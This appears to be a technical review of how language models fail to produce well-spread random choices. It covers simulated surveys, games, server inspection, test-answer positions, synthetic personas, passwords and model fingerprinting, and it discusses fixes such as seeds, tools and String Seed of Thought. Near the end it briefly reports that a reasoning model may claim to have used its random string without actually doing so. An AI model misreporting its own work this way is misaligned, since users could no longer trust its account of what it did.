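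The gap between the last two columns partly reflects the small number of draws. Even 30 perfect draws from the human distribution would be an average distance of 0.115 from it. If GPT-4 and Claude Opus had drawn perfectly from their own stated distributions, and the sampling error was independent of the error in those distributions, both would have scored roughly 0.25. GPT-4 scored fairly close to that, but Opus scored well above it.

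Raising the temperature helped some models much more than others. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's option probabilities this way, its distance from the human distribution fell from 0.550 to 0.273, which is better than the 0.363 of a uniform guess. Llama 3's distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. A high enough temperature would have made Llama 3's distribution uniform and brought its distance down to 0.363, so the chosen temperature can't have been the best one for Llama 3 on these questions.

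Human survey data can be noisy, so part of the error in the table probably comes from the book ratings themselves. Each participant rated 26 books, which gives about 38 ratings per book. If half of those came from Democrats, each book's distribution for that party is based on about 19 ratings. With so few ratings, even someone who knew exactly what Democrats think could expect a distance of up to 0.16 from the survey's distribution.

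### Why simulated respondents agree too much

Researchers who need individual answers, not just percentages, often use persona sampling, also called silicon sampling. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat this with many descriptions. They then pool the answers to estimate how the population would respond.

Jang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions, all with five-point scales. They used 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and drew the combinations from a Pew survey so that the personas resembled the American public. Every persona answered every question once, at a temperature of 1. The pooled answers had an average TV distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. A single request for the percentages, with no persona, gave a distance of 0.22. With only 100 answers, even a perfect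 sampler could be about 0.08 away, which is much too little to explain the gap.

To see how much each persona's answers varied, the researchers asked each of five personas 20 of the questions, 50 times each. In 57 of these 100 persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same. In 80 pairs, the most frequent answer made up more than 90% of the answers. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum.

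A real person would also give mostly the same answer if asked 50 times, so the repetition isn't wrong in itself. The trouble is that six characteristics describe a whole group of people who disagree with one another. If group g makes up a share w of the population and answers x with probability P(x | g), then the population's distribution is

P(x) = Σ w(g) P(x | g), summed over all groups g.

Suppose a population is split into two equal groups, and 60% of one and 80% of the other agree with a statement, so 70% agree overall. A model that always gives each group's most common answer would show 100% agreement. If the groups instead agree at rates of 40% and 60%, the same model gets the overall 50% right by coincidence, but it shows everyone in the first group disagreeing and everyone in the second agreeing.

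The example also suggests why better-matched personas wouldn't help much. Jang and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 actual respondents for each question, using the survey's weights, and giving GPT-4o their characteristics. The distance was 0.484, which wasn't statistically different from the 0.459 for the original personas, so the wrong mix of people can't explain the error. The new personas had only the same six characteristics, so this test doesn't show what effect a detailed biography would have.

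Stated percentages were closer to public opinion than persona answers were, even on the questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate. Jang and colleagues looked at the 25 questions with the worst stated distributions and found an average distance of 0.339 for those distributions and 0.494 for the persona answers. This is fairly strong evidence that stated percentages don't do better only where the model happens to know the public's opinion, because selecting questions by the errors of the stated distributions puts that method at a disadvantage. Persona answers also did worse than stated percentages on 24 other Pew questions with two to four options, which the researchers gave to three smaller open models.

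These comparisons can't show how well a model would estimate opinion that nobody has measured. Pew publishes its findings, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training. Jang and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower for populations outside the training data, and that users can't check the estimates without real answers.

### Does varying the prompt add real variety?

Some simulations need a separate answer from each person rather than a list of percentages. For these, Jang and colleagues tried varying the prompt from call to call while keeping the persona and the number of calls the same. They randomly chose one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona description, which gives 36 combinations.

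With GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also helped on three open models:

| Model | Persona answers | With varied prompts | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Llama's and Qwen2.5's stated averages leave out 4 and 18 questions, respectively, for which the model didn't return a usable distribution.

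On a subset of 13 questions, changing either the order or the phrasing alone gave a little over half of the improvement. Changing both gave nearly all of it, so the position of the persona hardly mattered. Changes to spaces, punctuation and opening words had little effect.

Varied prompts raised the average entropy of a persona's answers from 0.21 to 0.81 bits, out of a possible 2.32. The questions with the largest increases in entropy also tended to have the largest improvements in accuracy. But almost any added variety, even pure noise, would bring such concentrated answers closer to the human distribution. If a model always chose the third option on the list, shuffling the options would spread its answers evenly without making it better informed about people.

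Jang and colleagues recognize this problem and offer three tests of whether the new variety has any structure. The first compares Democratic-leaning personas with Republican-leaning ones. If the new variety were noise unrelated to the persona, it should hide differences between the parties, but the number of questions with a significant difference rose from 27 to 33 out of 50.

The second test compared the gap between the parties' answers with the real gap in Pew's data. Across 25 questions, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the number of gaps in the right direction rose from 16 (64%) to 19 (76%). Both results suggest real structure rather than noise, but they depend on a few questions.

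The third test is less convincing. With varied prompts, the distance between Qwen3 8B's pooled answers and the model's own stated distribution fell from 0.51 to 0.29. The pooled answers were then 0.36 from uniform. Jang and colleagues conclude that the answers moved towards the stated distribution and not towards uniform, but showing this requires knowing how far the original answers were from uniform. If that distance was 0.6, for example, the answers moved slightly more towards uniform than towards the stated distribution. Varied prompts probably add some real differences between groups, but part of the improvement may just be the answers becoming more evenly spread.

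### What a model states and what it would answer

Even when stated percentages are closest to human opinion, treating them as the model's own opinion distribution can be misleading. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated distributions with option probabilities on the World Values Survey, using three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. When the models had to answer for a particular country, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions.

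Stated distributions had better alignment scores than option probabilities, 0.84 to 0.88 compared with 0.77 to 0.80. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer or one close to it, but stated distributions better matched the spread of human answers. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one answer and 1 means it is spread evenly. Stated distributions were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, while option probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

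Asking a model for percentages is therefore the better way to estimate public opinion, but finding out which views a chatbot will express requires looking at its answers or their probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* describes some of the answers to which a model assigns the highest percentages as answers it would never give. This is true at a temperature of zero, but at higher temperatures the model can also give less likely answers.

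The researchers then tried to combine the two distributions with a weight w:

combined = w × option probabilities + (1 − w) × stated distribution.

The value of w was chosen so that the combination stays close to the stated distribution but usually has the same top answer as the option probabilities. Averaged over six models and three opinion datasets, agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%. The TV distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338, so the combination is a worse estimate of what people think. Even so, its entropy came much closer to the human level, which is possible because entropy does not depend on which answer has which probability.

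The answer format can also change which model comes closest to human opinion. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender in several formats. Of the three, Mistral 7B was closest to human answers when the models chose from a list or answered freely. When they instead rated their agreement with each option, Gemma 3 12B was the closest and Mistral the furthest away.

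The rating format also generally gave lower distances, partly because of how the researchers converted ratings into a distribution. They averaged the ratings for each option and rescaled the averages to add up to 1. Average ratings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become roughly 35%, 26%, 22% and 17%, so even clear preferences produce a fairly flat distribution. Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that repeated calls to a model show random variation in its output, not differences between people.

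### Learning from survey data

When researchers have real answers to some questions, they can use them to correct the model's estimates for others. Kambhatla and colleagues tested this with 15 models and 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey on science and health. They fitted a regression that uses the probability a model gives an answer to predict the share of people who chose it. They then rescaled the predictions for each question so that they added up to 100%.

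The correction improved alignment scores in about 95% of test settings, by 16.3% on average. Most of the gain came from distributions built from five single answers per question. For the five main models, the average score of these distributions rose from 64% to about 85%. Stated distributions rose from 80% to 85%. One to ten human distributions were usually enough to fit the regression. Naming a demographic group in the prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect.

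The regression seems to learn mainly how evenly the answers should be spread. Its input is only the probability of an option, not its meaning, so it cannot detect when a model underestimates support for a particular policy. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected results for prompts without group information were exactly 80.3%, although they came from four models and three methods. In these cases, the regression probably gave every option the same probability regardless of the models' estimates. If so, a uniform guess would have done just as well without any model.

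The correction also made the estimates worse for some groups. With stated distributions, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7% to 81.1%, but the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6% to 82.6%. Kambhatla and colleagues tested the correction only on the 10% of questions that they had not used for fitting, about four each from OpinionQA and the World Values Survey and one or two from the Wellcome survey. They also warn that predicting opinions from demographic labels can reduce people to those labels.

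Fine-tuning can use the content of the questions, because it changes the model itself. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 70% of OpinionQA's questions, using the full human distribution as the target for the next token. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen.

For comparison, Jo chose one temperature to fit the training questions and applied it to all of the original model's answers. That alone reduced the distance to 0.17, so flattening could account for more than half of the improvement. But a temperature can't change how the model ranks the options, and fine-tuning did clearly better. Choosing the best temperature for each question would give a distance of 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance.

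Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. It improved at least somewhat on nearly every combination, and some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID and testing on trust in institutions. The model may have learned how opinions on different subjects are related, or it may only have learned to spread its answers more widely, which would also improve results on almost every topic. A comparison with a single temperature on each new topic would help separate the two explanations.

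Training on OpinionQA improved the model's alignment with human opinion but lowered its accuracy on nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training on lettered answers disrupted how the model interprets the letters.

Open questions were much harder. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. The average total variation (TV) distance on new questions fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. For about 20% of them, none of the trained model's answers matched a human answer, even after training. The model also became somewhat worse at telling stories and jokes, and often stopped before the punchline.

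### Countries and languages

A model's estimates are also more accurate for some countries than for others. Liu and colleagues' 2025 study compared the distributions that models stated with answers from 66 countries and regions to 144 World Values Survey questions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Its estimates for China weren't especially good, even though a Chinese company developed it.

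It was also surprisingly close to Mongolia, and the researchers suggested that the model might have learned about the country indirectly, for instance from regional media. In *Speak vs. Know*, the same three researchers found a simpler explanation for a similar result. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 for OLMo 3.1, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so they resembled the model's rather flat stated distributions. When the researchers used their combined distribution instead, Mongolia fell to tenth. A high score for a country therefore doesn't establish that a model knows much about it.

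Prompts in a country's own language can help. Liu and colleagues tested eight languages on eight models and found higher scores in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. When the prompt already told the model to answer as someone from China, writing it in Chinese instead of English raised the average score from 0.836 to 0.859. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found no improvement when they translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish for an early version of Claude. The two studies used different models and different ways of obtaining the distribution, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

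Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 12 Asian countries and territories and concluded that models represent opinions on religion less well than other opinions. In their results, the models did worse on religion than on politics, but not consistently worse than on everything else. They report alignment scores of 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones for GPT-4o mini, and 94.6% and 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the two non-religious scores are identical to those for questions about politics and government alone. GPT-4o mini scored lower on questions about demographic matters such as age and income (88.8%) than on religion, and Gemini scored slightly lower on the remaining non-religious questions (89.5%) than on religion.

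Local languages had mixed effects in this study too. Asking Gemma 3 questions about Sri Lanka in Sinhala reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distribution of answers and people's from 0.47 to 0.32, but reduced the Hellinger distance only from 0.49 to 0.47. Both measures run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones, so the error remained large by both.

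## Games, tests and synthetic data that need randomness

A simulated survey with the wrong spread of answers gives a wrong estimate of public opinion. In other uses, someone such as an opponent in a game or a student taking a test can gain an advantage by guessing what the model will choose.

### Games in which every fixed move loses

A player who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. A mixed strategy avoids this by giving each move a probability and drawing a new move every round. Let r, p and s be a player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the opponent's average gain per round is r − s from playing paper, s − p from rock and p − r from scissors.

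When all three probabilities are 1/3, these gains are all zero, so even an opponent who knows the probabilities can't profit. The gains always add up to zero, so under any other mix at least one of them is positive. If both players mix evenly, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

West and Potts had the base and post-trained Llama 3.1 models from their random-number test play against a program that read their next-token probabilities. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds, with the earlier rounds in its prompt. In every round, the program countered the model's most likely move. In a second game, hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds.

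| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Full Tulu recipe | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base models did best in both games but were still far from uniform play. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, while the larger Llama-Instruct model gave one move a probability close to 100% in some rounds. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people are.

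Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities. The ten rock-paper-scissors programs that Misaki and Akiba used as opponents could see only past moves. However, West and Potts' program didn't always make the best reply. Against a player who chose rock 40% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 35%, it would play paper to counter rock and gain an average of 0.05 per round, while playing rock would gain 0.10.

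### Deciding to randomize and carrying it out

A model can lose a game that needs randomness because it doesn't see that it should randomize, or because it can't produce the probabilities it has chosen. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested separately whether models decide to randomize, by supplying the randomness for them. Two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round both players race one horse, the player with the faster horse earns a point, and no horse runs twice. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, because each of the opponent's horses is then equally likely to meet any of the seven, and no running order improves the opponent's expected score.

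Before each round, software suggested a randomly drawn horse to each model, which could race that horse or choose another. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, showed little tendency to follow these suggestions under any prompt. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them more when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium, especially against one another. Because that prompt told the models the answer, the result is better evidence that they follow advice than that they recognize when to randomize. Against weaker models, the stronger ones chose their own horses and exploited the opponent's habits, which is sensible because random play guarantees only an even result on average. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

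A newer paper, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), used a game in which the right mix is less obvious. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. The table gives Row's prize first, in multiples of a base amount.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability t, Column expects 2 − t from Left and 1 + t from Right. These are equal only when t is 1/2, and at any other value one choice is better for Column. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 1 + (k − 1)q from Top and 2 − q from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Raising k, Row's payoff when Row plays Top and Column plays Left, therefore leaves Row at 50/50 in equilibrium and makes Column play Left less often.

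Foster tested six models in both roles, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and let them reason before answering. When k was 8, the models chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People playing a similar game chose it 96% of the time. A Column player who knew this could expect at least 1.95 units by always playing Right, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. Row's expected prize would then fall from 1.88 units to about 1.

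In at least 48 of the 68 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium mix in its reasoning and then argued for a single action. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern in a biology task. A fragment of genetic sequence fits genes A and B equally well, and the model must assign it to one of them. Earlier, 1,000 fragments matched only A and 1,500 matched only B, so to keep these proportions the model should pick A with probability 0.4. All five models calculated this probability, but they picked B almost every time. If 500 such fragments all went to B, gene A's measured share would fall from 40% to 33%.

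Foster also gave the models a tool that returned random numbers. When a prompt stated the probabilities, all six models used the tool in nearly every decision and matched the stated probabilities about as closely as random sampling allows. In the game, the choice of whether to randomize was left to the models. Haiku drew random numbers in nearly every decision, but Gemma 4 did so in only 7% of decisions when k was 4 or 8. Foster estimated that an opponent who learned from half of a model's replies and played against the other half could gain 4% to 14% over the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. The gain against Haiku and Luna was indistinguishable from zero.

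A model can choose an action 50% of the time overall without mixing. With k at 2 and no tool, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Top was listed first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose it exactly 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium share, but anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice.

### Guarding four servers

Gu and colleagues turned the uniform choice among four servers into a security game. A model inspects one server per request, and an attacker who has watched its choices attacks one. If the model inspects that server, it blocks the attack. The attacker does best to pick the server that the model inspects least often. If pᵢ is the probability that the model inspects server i, the attacker's success rate is

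1 − min pᵢ.

The smallest of four inspection probabilities can't exceed 1/4, so the attacker can always succeed at least 75% of the time. Inspecting all four with equal probability limits the attacker's success rate to exactly 75%.

The models were prompted to select each server with equal probability, so they only had to carry out the draw. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attacker who chose D would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. The success rate was also 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

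Because of chance, even a perfect sampler's measured rate would average about 77% over 1,024 calls, but the Gemini results are still far from that. Uniform inspection blocks one attack in four, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would block about one in 1,000.

The formula also shows why entropy is a poor measure of safety here. A model that never inspects D but divides its inspections evenly among the other three has 1.58 bits of entropy, out of a possible 2, yet the attacker succeeds every time by choosing D.

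### Where the correct answer goes

Teachers and companies use language models to write multiple-choice questions. If the correct answers cluster at one letter, students can score well without knowing the subject. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical questions each, one per call, and told them to place the correct answer uniformly at random among A, B, C and D. All six failed a chi-square test for uniformity. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 54.6% of correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. On a 40-question test from GPT-OSS-120B, a student who always answered C could expect about 22 correct answers instead of 10.

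The position that models favor for the correct answer varies between model families. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) tested ten language models on school subjects and news articles, plus five image-capable models on pictures. Llama models often favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models favored B and C. Nearly all the models underused D. When the models listed four answers without letters, the correct one moved towards first place.

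These models wrote many questions per response, so they could balance the positions of the correct answers as they went. Tang and colleagues added an instruction to spread them roughly evenly across the batch. This nearly removed the bias for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on the news articles, but smaller models still had difficulty balancing the positions. As with other batch draws, the order can still be predictable when the totals are even.

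The position of the correct answer may be partly settled before the model writes any of the options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the network's internal values at the end of the question, and it predicted the correct letter better than chance. They then altered these values in Llama 3.2 3B to push correct answers from A to B. At the best setting, this moved a little over 22% of them.

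Test writers can remove the model's position bias without changing the network by having ordinary software shuffle the four options after the model writes them. The correct answer is then equally likely to appear in any position. Shuffling doesn't suit options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B", whose meaning depends on the order.

### Synthetic people

Developers also use language models to write descriptions that image generators turn into training data. Zhao and colleagues had the same six models each write 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, one per call. The prompt specified that sex and ethnicity should match US census figures, height should follow a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the coat should be any of seven colors with equal probability.

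| Model | Male | Hispanic | Asian | Standard deviation of height | Most common coat color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 20.0% | 6.5% | 10 cm | 14.3% each |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 0% | 33.5% | 3.0 cm | green, 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.4% | 6.0% | 28.5% | 5.6 cm | green, 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 27.1% | 4.9% | 3.9 cm | red, 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 6.5% | 17.0% | 0.9 cm | green, 96% |
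| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 1.5 cm | green, 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 10.3% | 29.1% | 3.9 cm | red, 54% |

Average heights were only 2 to 4 cm too high, but the heights varied much less than they should have. In the target distribution, 5.5% of people would be taller than 185 cm. If GPT-4o's heights followed a bell curve with their observed mean and standard deviation, only about one person in 50,000 would be that tall. An image collection built from these descriptions would contain almost no very tall or very short people.

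A tendency to choose the likeliest option doesn't explain the other errors. Women were slightly more common in the target, but GPT-4o described men three times out of four. It also described Asian people about five times as often as the target required and never described a Hispanic person. Qwen3 was fairly close to the target on ethnicity (a TV distance of 0.07, where a perfect sampler would average about 0.02) but far off on sex. Checking one attribute therefore gives little assurance about the others.

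Here too, ordinary software can draw the attributes and leave only the writing to the model. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a system that draws age, occupation, income and other attributes from census data before a language model fills in the person's description. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports using the same approach to create one million fictional Americans, after a language model working alone had failed to reproduce even simple distributions.

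Both systems draw the attributes jointly, which matters because attributes depend on each other. If software drew age and marital status separately, each could match the census while the collection contained too many widowed teenagers. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cautions that matching sex, age and region doesn't make a collection representative. The language model adds hobbies and opinions from its own distribution, and simulated survey respondents with census-like attributes still agreed with each other too much.

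### Passwords

Security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (February 2026) that AI agents will need passwords when they create accounts on their own. His post quotes research by the security company Irregular. In Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, 50 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times. Irregular estimated the entropy at 27 bits, compared with 98 for 16 characters drawn uniformly from a set of 70. Even the 27-bit estimate overstates how safe the passwords are, because it would correspond to 134 million possibilities if all were equally likely, whereas an attacker who tried the most common password first would be right 36% of the time.

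Coding agents can run a secure password generator, but as in Foster's game, having the tool doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used one when asked to "generate" a password, but could make up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one.

### Identifying a model by its favorites

Stable preferences also make it possible to identify a model from its answers. In Jang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls and Gemini 3 Flash in 91%. A single 42 hardly distinguishes them. But if 30 calls return 42 exactly 24 times, that result is about five times as likely from GPT-4o as from Gemini 3 Flash, since (0.78/0.91)²⁴ × (0.22/0.09)⁶ ≈ 5. Other questions add evidence, and the remaining six answers may help too, because the models have different second choices.

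A model's answers to requests for a random or arbitrary choice can help identify it, which is useful to customers who reach a model through a reseller and can't see which one is answering. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-word answers from 165 models to ten requests, such as a random number, a favorite color or a coin flip, in four languages. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence between answer distributions was 0.075 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 for different models.

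Bruckner attributes the differences to how each model splits text into tokens, what it learned in training and how post-training shifted its preferences. These are all fixed once training ends, so the same preferences recur across calls. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of such preferences in random sequences of two symbols. For most pairs of symbols, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other in fewer than a quarter of steps. In the remaining steps, the model clearly favored one symbol, so the random draw had less influence on the result.

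With all 40 combinations of request and language, Bruckner's test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of substitutes. This isn't accurate enough to prove fraud. If 50 of 1,000 services secretly used a different model, the test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 honest ones. Answers also vary somewhat between providers of the same model, and the test excludes models whose reasoning users can't turn off.

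A longer random sequence gives more information per request about which model produced it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models for 294 whole numbers from 1 to 355 in a single response. Their classifier identified the source of 92.7% of new sequences, and 97.1% when it had four sequences from the same model. Richardeau and colleagues used 32 sequences to distinguish 237 configurations of 25 models with 77% accuracy. The configurations differed in temperature, instructions or numerical precision.

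Both figures apply only when the source is on the list of known candidates. When Richardeau and colleagues made 10% of the configurations new to the classifier, it labeled only 41% of the new ones unfamiliar. Of all the configurations it labeled unfamiliar, 77% were on the list.

### When nobody can list the answers

An ordinary random number generator is enough when someone can write down the options and their probabilities. It can choose the server, shuffle the answers, draw a person's age or produce a password, and the language model's biases don't affect the draw. In a game, someone must first work out the right probability for each move. When those probabilities are known, Foster recommends giving them to the model along with a random number tool.

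Other tasks don't have such a list. Yang and Zhang consider automated research, where a system has to explore many ideas and balance promising but risky ones against safer ones. They point out that a model may not recognize which parts of a complex task need a random choice, and that assigning a probability to every option can be difficult.

Having the model write 20 research ideas and letting software pick one at random solves only part of this problem, because the model's preferences still determine which 20 ideas are available. If the model writes nearly the same list every time, repeating the process 1,000 times will explore only about 20 ideas.

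## Supplying randomness through seeds, prompts and tools

Drawing from a distribution takes two steps, producing random bits and turning them into an answer with the right probability. A model can be bad at the first and good at the second. GPT-4o, for example, correctly applied a 70/30 rule to its own poorly chosen random numbers. Most fixes that don't change the model's weights therefore supply better random bits, which can come from the prompt, a program or the model's own text.

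### Turning a random number into an answer

Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked Qwen3-32B to use it to pick one of seven colors: red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink or black. In their published example, the number was about 0.64. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal intervals, one for each color, and chose purple because the number fell in the fifth interval, from 4/7 to 5/7 (0.571 to 0.714). It checked this by multiplying 0.64 by 7 to get about 4.48, where the whole part, 4, means skipping the first four colors.

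If the probabilities are unequal, so are the intervals. For a target of 20% left, 40% right, 30% up and 10% down, "left" covers 0 to 0.2, "right" 0.2 to 0.6, "up" 0.6 to 0.9 and "down" 0.9 to 1. The number 0.64 therefore gives "up".

A normal distribution has no list of outcomes, but it does have a cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), which is the probability of a value no greater than x. The inverse-CDF method takes a random number u and finds the value at which the CDF equals u:

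x = F⁻¹(u).

This gives the right distribution because x is below any value c exactly when u is below F(c), which happens with probability F(c) because u is uniform. For heights with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the formula becomes x = 169 + 10 × Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the CDF of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.64) is about 0.36, u = 0.64 gives a height of 172.6 cm.

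Qwen3-32B solved such a case without a calculator. Given a mean of −23, a standard deviation of 1 and u = 0.02501, it started from the familiar value Φ⁻¹(0.025) ≈ −1.96, adjusted it slightly and correctly answered −24.96.

Gu and colleagues ran the same goodness-of-fit tests on these conversions as on direct sampling. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass:

| Qwen3 model size | Digits 0 to 9 | Normal distribution |
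|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have the same p-value for digits, which is what would happen if they had all converted the same random numbers without a mistake. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter models had failed badly when they sampled without a random number in the prompt, so for these targets their weakness is in producing random bits. Gemini 3.0 Pro could also convert random numbers into a mixture of two normal distributions, but Gu and colleagues warn that conversion may fail for more complicated targets.

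### Simulating a generator

Most random number generators in software are fixed procedures. A common type stores a number called the state and produces each new state by multiplying the old one by a constant, adding another constant and taking the remainder after a division. The first state comes from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.

A model can carry out such a procedure in its reasoning. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a generator and a different seed for each call, but did not let them run any code. When the task was to generate a digit from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B's answer matched the code's real output in 97.5% of calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 94.3%, and Qwen3-1.7B's in 21.3%. The models struggled with a generator for the normal distribution, which needs two uniform random numbers. The generator's state had become very large by the second number, and the models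 made mistakes when multiplying it.

The method failed when the models also had to choose the seed, because they kept choosing the same few seeds. Correct arithmetic can't fix this, since a fixed procedure turns each seed into exactly one answer. If a model chose 42 as its seed in 78% of calls, which is how often GPT-4o gives 42 as a random number, at least 78% of its answers would be identical. More generally, the entropy of the answers can't exceed the entropy of the seeds.

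### Code tools that restart with the same seed

A model that can run code doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python sandbox, the models always called a standard random number function, but separate calls returned the same number. Each call started a fresh copy of the sandbox, and the environment had probably fixed the seed, so every copy began with the same number. You can't see this problem in the generated code or in a single answer.

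When told to seed the generator from the current time, Gemini 3.0 Pro added the necessary line of code and then sampled correctly. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left the line out. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favor certain numbers, which matters when sending hundreds of requests in parallel.

A time-based seed is also unsuitable for passwords. A clock precise to the microsecond has only a million possible readings per second, so an attacker who knows when the program ran has few seeds to try.

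Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so the model neither writes code nor handles a seed. The tool's provider can check it by starting several fresh sessions and comparing the first numbers they return.

### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba proposed String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that needs no outside source of randomness. The model first writes a string of characters that looks random, then calculates a choice from the whole string and gives its answer.

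To simulate a fair coin flip, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a 32-character string beginning "7fG2#kL9". It had decided to add up the characters' standard numerical codes (55 for "7" and 102 for "f", for example) and answer heads if the sum was even and tails if it was odd. To tell whether the sum was odd or even, it only had to count the odd codes. There were 13, so the sum was odd and the answer was tails. With more than two options, the model divides the sum by the number of options and uses the remainder to choose one.

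For unequal probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 often used a rolling hash, which also depends on the order of the characters. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, it started at 0 and, for each character, multiplied the current number by 256, added the character's code and kept the last two digits. The first three characters had codes 56, 115 and 68, so the number went from 56 to 51 to 24. The final number was 29, and numbers below 30 meant heads, so the model answered heads.

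The prompt doesn't specify either calculation. A much shorter version worked about as well, but Misaki and Akiba stress that the model must write out the calculation. Otherwise, a reasoning model may claim to have used the string without doing so.

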